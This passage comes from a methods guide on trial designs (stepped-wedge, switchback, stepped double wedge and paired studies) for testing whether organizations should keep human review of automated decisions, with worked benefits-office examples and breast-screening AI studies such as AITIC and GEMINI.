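If the last step shows that the trial would be too imprecise, the organization may do better to accept some contamination. Contamination that removes a quarter of the effect requires 78% more cases, as in the earlier example, but randomizing reviewers with 5,000 cases each, instead of individual cases, requires six times as many. On precision alone, randomizing reviewers is better only if contamination would otherwise remove more than about 59% of the effect. But contamination also biases the estimate, which more cases can't correct, so accepting it is safest when it makes the arms more alike and the log can be used to estimate roughly by how much.

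Removing the source of contamination is often better than choosing a larger unit. A benefits agency with six offices, a common pool of claims and a two-week backlog might want to test whether it should stop reviewing claims, but worry that reviewers will have too much time per claim during the trial. Randomizing days won't help, because reviewers would work through the backlog on automated-only days. Randomizing offices would contain the problem, but six offices are too few to randomize. The agency could instead randomize claims and move a randomly chosen half of its reviewers to unrelated work, so that the remaining reviewers have the usual amount of time for each claim.

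## Staggered rollouts and alternating periods

Six offices are too few to assign each one permanently to a pathway, but a trial can learn more from them if every office uses both pathways at different times. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, all sites or reviewers adopt the new pathway, in a random order over time. Suppose an agency has four offices that process claims automatically, and it wants to introduce human review. It draws the order by lot, and one office starts each month:

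| Office | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Automated | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| East | Automated | Automated | Review | Review | Review |
| South | Automated | Automated | Automated | Review | Review |
| West | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated | Review |

Organizations often like this design because they already planned to roll out the new pathway gradually, so they only have to randomize the order. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes an American hospital group that chose this design for note-taking software because the group couldn't start all of its clinicians at once. Sites are also easier to recruit when all of them will eventually get the new pathway.

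The design can also provide stronger evidence from a small number of sites. The four offices can adopt review in 24 different orders. If review has no effect, the chance that the actual order gives the most favourable result is 1 in 24, compared with 1 in 6 for a trial in which two of the four offices get review permanently.

### Separating the new pathway from the calendar

Review becomes more common as the trial goes on, so anything else that changes over the same months can look like an effect of review. Suppose review does nothing, but a clearer claim form reduces the error rate in every office from 10% in month 1 to 9%, 8%, 7% and 6% in the following months. An analyst who ignores the calendar will average the ten office-months in each condition:

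$$\text{automated: }\frac{4(10)+3(9)+2(8)+1(7)}{10}=9\%\qquad \text{review: }\frac{1(9)+2(8)+3(7)+4(6)}{10}=7\%$$

In each of months 2, 3 and 4, offices with review have exactly the same error rate as offices without it. Review appears to remove two errors per 100 claims only when the comparison mixes different months.

*Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* describes a stepped-wedge trial in three Australian hospitals that began as the COVID-19 pandemic arrived. Emergency visits in Queensland fell by almost 20% during lockdown, while the hospitals were still providing usual care. The drop may have shortened hospital stays in the comparison period and made the feedback loop look worse than it was.

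The standard analysis comes from a 2007 paper by the statisticians Hussey and Hughes. For claim $k$ in office $i$ and month $j$, their model is

$$Y_{ijk}=\mu+\beta_j+\theta X_{ij}+\alpha_i+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

- $Y_{ijk}$ is the outcome, here 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. The model was designed for continuous outcomes, so for errors it is an approximation.
- $\mu$ is the average error rate in month 1, before any office has review.
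- $\beta_j$ is the difference between month $j$ and month 1 that all offices share, so $\beta_1=0$.
- $X_{ij}$ is 1 if office $i$ has review in month $j$, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $\theta$ is the effect of review, which the trial is trying to estimate.
- $\alpha_i$ is the lasting difference between office $i$ and the average office.
- $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the remaining variation between claims.

In the example, the model finds that $\beta_j$ falls by one point a month and that $\theta$ is zero.

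The adjustment works only if the background trend is the same in every office (*Power and sample size for cluster randomized and stepped wedge trials*, 2020). If the new form reaches North two months before the others, the estimated effect of review will include part of the new form's benefit. The model also treats differences between offices as permanent. They often change over time, according to *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026), and ignoring these changes can make the confidence interval too narrow.

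### When the effect grows or fades

The model has a single $\theta$, so it assumes that review has its full effect in the first month and keeps it. But new reviewers may take months to learn which outputs to distrust, and experienced ones may start approving everything. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that when the effect changes over time, the model estimates a weighted sum of the effects in each month since adoption, and some of the weights can be negative.

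The weights depend on how much of the variation in monthly office averages comes from lasting differences between offices. If that share is half, which is about right for 1,000 claims per office per month and the intracluster correlation of 0.001 assumed earlier, their formula gives a four-office trial these weights:

$$\hat\theta \approx 0.90\,\theta_1+0.30\,\theta_2-0.05\,\theta_3-0.15\,\theta_4$$

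Here $\theta_1$ is the effect in an office's first month of review, $\theta_2$ is the effect in its second, and so on. The table applies the weights to four invented patterns of effects, measured in percentage points of errors removed.

| Pattern | Effect in months 1 to 4 of review | True average | Estimate from the constant-effect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
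| Growing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Fading | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Delayed | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 1.5 | −0.7 |

With the growing effect, the estimate is smaller than the effect in any single month, and with the delayed effect, helpful review looks harmful. This happens because no automated office is left in month 5, so the model estimates the general change in errors that month from offices that already have review. If North's reviewers are still improving, the model counts part of their improvement as a general fall in errors and subtracts it from the estimated effect of review.

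The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month since adoption and take their plain average, $(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3+\theta_4)/4$. This estimate is less precise. In the four-office trial, only North reaches a fourth month of review, so $\theta_4$ depends on one office in one month. Longer steps also help, and so does leaving out the first weeks after each office switches, if the effect settles quickly.

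The effect of review can also change with the calendar rather than with an office's experience of it. A new benefit rule in month 4 might make review more useful in every office at once, however long each has had it. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, show that a model built for one kind of change can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the other kind occurs. The constant-effect model works fairly well when effects change with the calendar, so the remedy above isn't always an improvement. Analysts need to decide which kind of change is more likely, preferably before they see the data.

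### Stepped-wedge trials of clinical algorithms

Hospitals have run several of these trials to test software alerts. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports one at four stroke centres in the Houston area in 2021 and early 2022. The software checked brain scans for a blocked large artery and, if it found one, sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, usually within minutes. After four months without alerts, the centres switched them on one at a time, six weeks apart. Among 243 patients who had a procedure to remove the clot, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of 100 minutes before the alerts.

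The main analysis had no term for calendar time, although the researchers had chosen the design because hospitals were constantly trying to shorten this delay. When they added a steady monthly trend, the estimate hardly changed, at 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. They decided in advance that the academic hospital would go last, to give it time to prepare, so chance determined the order of only three centres. With six possible orders, a test based on the random assignment alone could not give a p-value below 1 in 6, so the result relies heavily on the statistical model. Deaths also fell, from 31% to 13% of patients, which seems far too large a drop for an 11-minute gain to explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation.

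A much larger trial tested a sepsis alert in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, with five more wards switching on the alert every two months. The alert used a simple bedside score rather than machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports lower mortality among the 29,442 patients in wards with the alert, out of 60,055 patients in total. The alert ran silently in each ward before staff could see it, so the hospitals could record when it would have fired. According to the trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the clinical teams learned each ward's start date only a month ahead, which limited how early they could prepare.

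This trial provides stronger evidence than the stroke trial because it has many more units and steps. But it ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic began partway through. Adjusting for calendar time corrects for the pandemic only to the extent that it affected all wards alike.

Other alerts have done less well. Scott and colleagues tested a machine-learning alert for septic shock in a stepped-wedge trial and found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes they evaluated, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. Four Korean hospitals finished recruiting in March 2026 for a trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027, according to the trial's protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

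None of these trials removed human review. They randomized when clinicians started to receive an algorithm's output, and clinicians still made the treatment decisions.

### Switching back and forth

An office can also alternate between pathways by day or week in random order, which researchers call a *switchback* design. The English chest X-ray trial used this design, turning alerts on and off by day. With frequent switching, early and late months contain both pathways, so adoption is not tied to the calendar.

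The main risk of alternating periods is *carry-over*, in which one period affects the next. Suppose automated-only days produce complaints that reviewers have to answer the following morning. If the next day is a review day, reviewers have less time for that day's claims and catch fewer errors. The trial then underestimates how well review would work if the office used it every day.

Researchers can limit carry-over by leaving a gap between periods, called a *washout*, so the old effect can fade, or by ignoring data from just after each switch. If the complaints take two days to clear, an office that switches weekly can discard Monday and Tuesday after each switch and keep the other three working days. An office that switches daily would have almost no clean data. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that periods much longer than the carry-over also waste data.

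A trial that ignores carry-over may have to run much longer to reach the same precision. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study systems where each period's influence fades quickly. With a standard switchback design, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving it takes a trial eight times as long. Without carry-over, four times as long would be enough. Discarding the data from just after each switch makes the error shrink almost as fast as it would without carry-over.

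No practical washout period will make a reviewer forget what she has learned. If half the reviewers work with an algorithm's advice in week 1 and without it in week 2, while the others do the reverse, the analyst can't separate lasting effects of the advice from a change in its usefulness between the weeks. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) solves this by adding two groups, one that has the treatment in both weeks and one that never has it. The analyst can then compare, in week 2, reviewers who have just lost the advice with reviewers who never had it.

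### Four effects of repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi extend this idea to any number of periods. They consider people who make a series of decisions, some with an algorithm's recommendation and some without, and ask how each person's history changes the result. Let $\bar Y_t(\cdot)$ be the average outcome of decision $t$ under a given history, where higher is better. In the parentheses, $\mathbf 1$ means that every earlier decision came with a recommendation, $\mathbf 0$ means that none did, and the last entry shows whether decision $t$ itself comes with one.

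$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Global effect:}\quad \tau_t&=\bar Y_t(\mathbf 1,1)-\bar Y_t(\mathbf 0,0)\\
\text{Immediate effect:}\quad \delta_t&=\bar Y_t(\mathbf 0,1)-\bar Y_t(\mathbf 0,0)\\
\text{Habituation effect:}\quad \Delta_t&=\bar Y_t(\mathbf 1,1)-\bar Y_t(\mathbf 0,1)\\
\text{Skilling effect:}\quad \lambda_t&=\bar Y_t(\mathbf 1,0)-\bar Y_t(\mathbf 0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect compares constant advice with no advice, which is usually the comparison an organization wants. It is the sum of the immediate effect, which is what advice does the first time someone sees it, and the habituation effect, which is the change once they are used to it. The skilling effect is the change in people's unaided decisions after they lose advice they had always received.

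Suppose that, by their 100th case, doctors who have never had advice get 80% of decisions right. The figure is 88% for doctors seeing advice for the first time, 84% for those who have always had it, and 77% for those who have just lost it. The immediate effect is +8 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the global effect is +4. The skilling effect is −3, so the doctors have become worse at working alone. Reporting only the global effect would hide the loss of half the initial benefit.

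If advice helps at first and then helps less, people may be relying on it too much or ignoring it. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training or showing advice only where it is most useful. If advice does harm at first but improves with practice, people could practise before using it on real cases.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four effects. Some people always receive advice and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at randomly assigned times, as in an ordinary stepped-wedge trial, and the rest start with it and lose it at randomly assigned times. At each time, simple differences between group averages estimate the four effects without any model of how behaviour changes. These estimates require that people don't influence one another's decisions, that they don't change their behaviour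 in anticipation of a switch, and that the algorithm stays the same.

Wang and Baiocchi also derive group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error of the four estimates. With two periods and 100 people, about 31 never get advice, 25 always do, 25 gain it and 18 lose it. The never-advised group is the largest because it is the comparison group for three of the four effects.

Varying whether a person receives advice from one decision to the next makes the estimate of the global effect less precise. With five decisions per person, the same formulas imply that about 83% of participants contribute to that estimate at the second decision, but only 27% do at the fifth. An organization that cares only about the global effect would do better to give each person advice either always or never.

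Randomizing case by case uses the data even more efficiently, but its estimate is biased if behaviour depends on past exposure. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three simple patterns. In the table, $p$ is the share of cases with advice, $a$ is the algorithm's accuracy, and $b$ is the largest change that past exposure can make to the probability of agreeing with the algorithm. The example uses the earlier figures for automation bias, $p=0.5$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$.

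| Pattern | Long-run bias in the estimated global effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: people agree more with all recommendations | $-(1-p)(2a-1)b$ | −8 points |
| Alert fatigue: people agree less as they see mistakes | $+(1-p)(2a-1)(1-a)b$ | +0.8 points |
| Gradual calibration: people agree more when the algorithm is right and less when it is wrong | $-(1-p)b$ | −10 points |

The bias from alert fatigue is small here because an algorithm that is right 90% of the time makes few mistakes for people to react to.

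The number of decision-makers mainly determines whether removing the bias is worth the loss of precision. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias with $b=0.2$, the double wedge had a lower overall error than case-level randomization once a trial had about 175 decision-makers. This threshold rose to about 833 with $b=0.1$ and about 3,678 with $b=0.05$. Under alert fatigue, it was more than 5,800 even with $b=0.2$. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, so most trials would have been too small to benefit if they estimated only the global effect. The double wedge is more useful for estimating the other three effects, which case-level randomization can't estimate without extra assumptions.

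Few trials have looked for such changes. The 51 out of 274 mentioned earlier include trials that tested for lingering effects after people lost the algorithm's help. Only two of the 274 used a stepped-wedge design. These counts are approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one researcher checked the ones it selected. She corrected 36 entries on repeated exposure but couldn't correct for relevant papers the tool had missed.

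### When human review starts and stops

The four effects apply to human review if offices, rather than individuals, gain or lose it. The global effect compares an office that has always reviewed its claims with one that never has. The immediate effect is what review achieves in its first month, and the habituation effect is how much it improves or worsens as reviewers gain experience or stop paying attention.

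The skilling effect means something different in trials of human review. A doctor who loses an algorithm's advice still makes the decision, so any loss of skill affects the patient. When an office stops reviewing claims, the algorithm decides, and the reviewers' skills no longer affect the decisions. If the algorithm hasn't changed, $\lambda_t$ can differ from zero only because earlier review had lasting effects, such as corrected records or claimants who have learned to send better documents.

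Such traces matter to an organization considering dropping review. Suppose offices that have always reviewed claims get 96% right, offices that have never reviewed them get 92%, and offices that have just stopped get 93%. The global effect is 4 points, but the immediate loss from stopping is only $\tau_t-\lambda_t=3$ points. The loss grows towards 4 as the corrected records go out of date, so a one-month trial would make dropping review look safer than it is.

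Human review also breaks one of Wang and Baiocchi's assumptions, that the pathway affects people only through the decision. Review can delay a payment even when it doesn't change the decision. The office-level differences still measure the pathway's total effect, including the effect of delay, but the analyst can't attribute all of it to better or worse decisions.

Hospitals have staggered both the start of human review and the removal of a safeguard. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes a trial in which ten hospitals started, in random order and two weeks apart, to have specialist teams review antibiotic prescriptions for patients going home. The teams reviewed doctors' decisions, not an algorithm's. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* describes a non-inferiority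 trial in which Australian wards stopped using alarms that warn staff when a patient gets up, again at staggered times. A benefits agency could withdraw human review from its offices in the same way, setting in advance how many extra errors it would accept. To learn whether staff could still review claims competently after a long automated-only period, the agency would also have to restart review in some offices, which the double wedge doesn't include.

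## Running every case through both pathways

A *paired design* runs every case through both pathways and compares the two decisions. In a stepped-wedge or switchback trial, by contrast, every office uses both pathways, but each claim goes through only one. Breast-screening researchers often use paired designs because software can process a mammogram in the background while radiologists read it. A paired study doesn't need randomization, since both decisions concern the same woman and images.

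A case on which the two pathways disagree is a *discordant case*. Only one decision can take effect, so the programme needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which one to act on. If it acts on the human decision and only records the algorithm's, nobody does a biopsy when only the algorithm suspects cancer, and nobody learns whether it was right. The algorithm then gets no credit for cancers that people miss, so it can at best match the human reviewers in the comparison. Most paired screening studies therefore follow up an alarm from either pathway.

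### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a study runs 30,000 mammograms through a human pathway and an automated-only one, and follows up every alarm.

| | Automated-only pathway finds the cancer | Automated-only pathway misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathway finds the cancer | 180 | 10 |
| Human pathway misses it | 40 | Unknown |

The 180 cancers that both pathways find can't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 50. If the pathways were equally good, each of those 50 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even. If $b$ is the number that only the automated pathway finds and $c$ the number that only the human pathway finds, then

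$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-10}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 4.2$$

By convention, a $z$ above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant. Fifty fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly only about once in 42,000 tries.

Now suppose that a trial instead randomizes 60,000 women into two arms of 30,000, and the pathways find cancers at the same rates. One arm has 190 detected cancers and the other has 220. The difference is still 30, but now both totals vary by chance:

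$$z\approx\frac{220-190}{\sqrt{220+190}}\approx 1.5$$

This result isn't statistically significant. In the paired study, the 180 cancers found by both pathways don't affect the comparison because they occur in the same women. In a trial with separate arms, each arm has different women, and one might by chance include 20 more of these cancers than the other. To match the paired result, the randomized trial would need about eight times as many women, or 490,000 in total. The paired design has such a large advantage because the pathways mostly agree, and the advantage shrinks as they disagree more.

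The same test applies to human review of benefit claims, where the discordant cases are the decisions that reviewers changed. Team A, in the earlier example, corrected 120 errors and introduced 48, so $z=72/\sqrt{168}\approx 5.6$. The pathway-effect formula also uses the difference between errors corrected and errors introduced.

McNemar's test gives every discordant case the same weight, even if some errors are much worse than others. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read 15,356 German mammograms, and a program read them independently. The radiologists found 105 cancers and the program found 102. The program found 10 that the radiologists missed, and missed 13 that they found, so $z$ is only about 0.6. But nine of the program's 10 were invasive cancers, all of a lower-risk type, while four of the 13 it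 missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The numbers are small, but they show why a study should describe its discordant cases as well as count them.

### AITIC: leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a pathway in which no person would read most of the mammograms. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, report on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial didn't randomize anything. Every examination went through two pathways:

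- *Standard pathway.* Two radiologists read the images without AI.
- *AI pathway.* Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

The AI pathway was therefore automated-only for examinations with low scores. But no woman depended on the software alone, because two radiologists also read her images for the standard pathway.

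The AI pathway needed 63.6% fewer readings. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, a relative increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The rest of this table follows from the counts of discordant cancers in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial.

| | Scores 1–7 | Scores 8–10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
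| Examinations | 19,917 | 11,384 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found by both pathways | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Found only by the standard pathway | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Found only by the AI pathway | 0 | 54 | 54 |

McNemar's test on the last column gives $z=30/\sqrt{78}\approx 3.4$. The AI pathway clearly found more cancers, but it combined two changes. Giving radiologists the software's help on the higher-scoring examinations found a net 41 more cancers, while leaving the low-scoring examinations unread missed 11. Keeping the software's help on the higher scores and having two people read the low scores would have found 239 cancers, compared with 228 for the AI pathway.

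Human reading found those 11 cancers among examinations that the software would otherwise have decided alone. That is about 0.55 per 1,000 low-scoring examinations (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.0). Finding them took nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer, compared with about 120 per cancer among the higher-scoring examinations in the standard pathway. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere, but it should weigh the 11 cancers when it does. A full comparison would also count the false alarms that radiologists raised among the low-scoring examinations, because leaving those examinations unread would avoid them.

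The figure also depends on the programme's rules. Córdoba normally recalls a woman if either reader wants to, without further discussion, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. A percentage in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, implies that 10 of the 11 cancers were each spotted by only one of the two readers. If each reader was equally likely to be the one who spotted them, a single reader would have found about six of the 11. A programme that holds a consensus discussion might also have dismissed some of the cancers.

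ScreenPoint Medical compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. That comparison is too favourable, because the AI pathway missed 24 cancers that the standard pathway found. In 13 of those, the software gave a high enough score for a human reading, but the radiologists in the AI pathway didn't recall the woman. Those 13 are misses by the AI pathway, but they aren't evidence about whether it is safe to leave images unread.

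Nine of the 11 low-scoring cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. That is about 1 per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, against 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary digital mammograms. With so few cancers, the difference could be partly chance, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the average of the two. Overall detection by tomosynthesis was about the same in both pathways, so that result alone doesn't show the higher rate of cancers in unread examinations.

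*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, a Norwegian paper, provides a rough check. It calculates that treating scores of 1 to 7 as negative would have removed 70.8% of examinations from the radiologists' workload and missed 21 of 688 screen-detected cancers (3.1%). In AITIC, the low-scoring group contained 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found (5.6%).

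### AITIC's recall rate

Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval lies above the non-inferiority margin of a 5% relative increase, so the AI pathway clearly failed this test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, but the paper's abstract reports that it did not.

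The AI pathway recalled about 220 more women than the standard pathway and found 30 more cancers. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. The whole increase came from examinations that radiologists read with the software's help, since the AI pathway left low-scoring examinations unread and never recalled those women.

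It's harder to judge whether finding each of the 30 additional cancers was a benefit. The AI pathway found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would have become dangerous, but others might never have caused symptoms.

ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the American clearance nor the European certificate for its software yet covers leaving examinations unread.

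### GEMINI: one live pathway and sixteen simulations

A paired study that records every reader's opinion can test many pathways on the same women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a non-randomized study that evaluated 17 ways of using one AI product among 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Two people read each examination without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled disagreements.

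Only one of the 17 pathways ran live. If the usual process ended in no recall but the AI recommended one, two or three senior readers reviewed the images again with the AI's marks on them. Across 1,345 examinations, they recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. The usual process had found 106, so the additional review increased detection by 10.4%. For four of the 11, the usual process had already included a third reader.

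This live review also shows how much people reduce false alarms. The AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, while the usual process recalled 4.5%. Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have more than tripled recalls. The senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flagged examinations, most often because older images showed the same feature unchanged. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that experienced readers were willing to override the AI. But the women whose examinations were dismissed had no further tests, so the number of cancers among them won't be known until follow-up data are available.

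The other 16 pathways are recalculations from the recorded opinions. In one kind, called "triage negatives", the AI replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's opinion that no recall is needed. For those examinations, the researchers ignored the second reader's recorded opinion. With one setting of the AI, this removed 37% of the readings and 12.2% of the recalls without missing any cancer that the usual process had found. A more aggressive version also let the AI replace the second reader when its result matched a first reader's opinion in favor of recall. This version removed 44% of the readings and missed one cancer.

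The researchers' chosen main pathway combines triage negatives with the live additional review. It would find 10.4% more cancers, leave the recall rate about the same, and reduce readings by up to 31%. The 31% reduction applies if one senior reader does each additional review. With two or three, as in the live study, the reduction would be 25% or 19%.

In all 17 pathways, at least one person reads every image, so GEMINI can't show what would happen without human reading. The simulations also assume that the first reader would behave the same way if there were often no second reader, and that a lighter workload wouldn't affect anyone's performance. GEMINI didn't test either assumption. The AI couldn't process about one examination in ten, so a whole programme would gain less than these figures suggest.

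### ScreenTrustCAD and two older trials

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier paired study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system independently read images from 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three suspected cancer, two radiologists discussed the case, with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers then worked out which cancers would have been found with each combination of first readers.

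One radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. AI as the only first reader would have found 246, with 47% fewer recalls. This last pathway is automated-only for women whose images the AI passes as normal, but two radiologists still decide whether to recall the others. Although the totals are similar, the radiologists and the AI again disagreed on individual cancers, with 23 flagged only by the radiologists and 19 only by the AI.

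Those 19 may understate what the AI could find. Subtraction gives 1,898 examinations that only the AI flagged, and the consensus discussions led to recalls for 87 of them, or 5%. When at least one radiologist had flagged the examination, the recall rate was 40%. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. Among the women they did recall, cancer was somewhat more common when only the AI had flagged the examination (22% against 15%), which fits this explanation. Because both pathways ended in the same consensus discussion, human opinions from one affected the results of the other.

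Two older English trials, CADET II (published in 2008) and MAVARIC (published in 2011), randomly assigned some cases to a single pathway and the rest to both. CADET II tested whether one reader with detection software could replace two readers of mammograms, and the single reader found about as many cancers as the two. MAVARIC tested software that selects the parts of a cervical sample for a person to examine, and readers found fewer serious abnormalities with the software than without it. The single-pathway cases let researchers check whether people read differently when a case will also go through a second pathway.

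### What a paired study can't show

Nobody knows how many cancers both pathways missed, so a paired study can't measure the *sensitivity* of either one, meaning the share of all cancers that it finds. It can still compare the two. If AITIC's women had $N$ cancers in total, the ratio of the sensitivities is

$$\frac{228/N}{198/N}=\frac{228}{198}\approx 1.15$$

whatever $N$ is. With 300 cancers in total, the AI pathway would have found 76% of them and the standard pathway 66%. With 400, the figures would be 57% and about 50%. The same gap affects error capture. Human readers caught 11 of the cancers that AITIC's software passed as normal, but nobody can calculate what share this is until the cancers that they also missed come to light.

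Follow-up fills part of this gap, because some of the cancers that both pathways missed will appear as interval cancers. But as Dembrower and colleagues point out, interval cancers can't be used to compare the pathways. If one pathway misses a cancer and the other finds it, the woman is treated and the cancer never appears as an interval cancer. The MASAI trial could compare interval cancers because each woman went through only one pathway.

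For the same reason, a paired study prevents the harm that an organization would most like to measure. The 11 women in AITIC whose cancers the software classified as normal learned about them immediately. Under the AI pathway alone, some would have found a lump months later, and others would have waited two years for their next screening. The trial shows how many cancers the software missed, but not how much harm the delay would have caused.

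Readers also know that they are in a study and that an AI is examining the same images. The usual process in GEMINI found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that awareness of the study may have improved the readers' work, though they also mention longer gaps between screenings after the pandemic and ordinary variation in cancer rates. If awareness did help, the AI was compared with readers who were performing better than they normally would.

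### When to pair and when to randomize

*Randomised comparisons of medical tests: sometimes invalid, not always efficient* (Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol, 2000) proposes giving both tests to every patient and randomizing only those whose results disagree. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) summarizes the efficiency argument for this design before objecting to it. If two tests give a patient the same result, she gets the same treatment whichever test her doctor follows. Her outcome therefore can't show which test is better, and including her in a randomized comparison only adds noise.

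This design can measure consequences that a purely paired study can't, because it randomizes which pathway's decision takes effect. It also needs far fewer cases than a conventional trial. If the pathways disagree on a share $d$ of cases, and following one instead of the other changes the outcome of those cases by $\Delta$ on average, a conventional trial has to detect an effect of only $d\Delta$ across all cases. If outcomes vary about as much among discordant cases as among the rest, the discordant-only trial needs only $d$ times as many cases as a conventional trial.

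Suppose a benefits office finds that its reviewers and its algorithm disagree on 6% of claims. Among those, 20% of claimants fall into debt if the reviewer's decision takes effect and 30% if the algorithm's does. Across all claims, that is a difference of 0.6 percentage points. If about a quarter of all claimants fall into debt, a conventional trial would need roughly 164,000 claims for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A trial that randomized only the claims on which the two disagree would need about 9,800, of which it would randomize around 590. *Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) studies a similar design, in which everyone has both tests and researchers follow up only people whose two results differ. It reports that, in one example from the medical literature, this design was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial.

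Rodger and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that staff and patients would know that the tests disagree when treatment is assigned at random. A doctor who has seen a worrying result may be unwilling to follow a random assignment that goes against it, and patients may refuse to take part. Hooper and colleagues recommend randomizing before testing, so that patients consent and join an arm before anyone knows whether the tests disagree. This makes recruitment easier, but somebody still has to act against one of the two results. The second objection is that patients whose tests disagree may differ from other patients, so the results may not generalize. This matters if the office wants to know how claimants in general fare, but less if it only wants to choose between the pathways, since the choice affects only claims on which the pathways disagree.

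Rodger and colleagues would rather randomize whole groups of patients to one test or the other, because finding more disease doesn't always help. They describe a trial in which adding a blood test to an ultrasound scan detected 4% more blood clots in the leg but didn't improve the outcomes that mattered, probably because the extra clots were harmless.

A paired comparison is valid only if running one pathway does not change the other's input. Rodger and colleagues give the example of venography, an X-ray of the veins that may cause clots. If a patient has a clear venogram and a second test finds a clot the next day, the second test looks wrong even if the clot is real. In a benefits office, a reviewer might phone a claimant, who then uploads a missing payslip before the algorithm processes the claim. The office can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the file when the claim arrives and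 giving the algorithm only that copy.

An office that cares about the delay that review causes needs separate arms, because every claimant in a paired study waits for the reviewer.

Pairing can also be expensive, because people have to review every case. In one variant, each participant is randomly assigned one of the two tests, and only a small fraction also take the other. According to *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, this design requires about twice as many participants as a fully paired study, but a similar number of tests.

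Choosing at random which decision to follow when the two pathways disagree is easiest to justify if neither decision could do serious harm. A benefits office could randomize whether to ask a claimant for one more document, but no screening programme could randomize whether to send a woman home after a radiologist had seen a suspicious mass.

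## How reviewers change when they know about the trial

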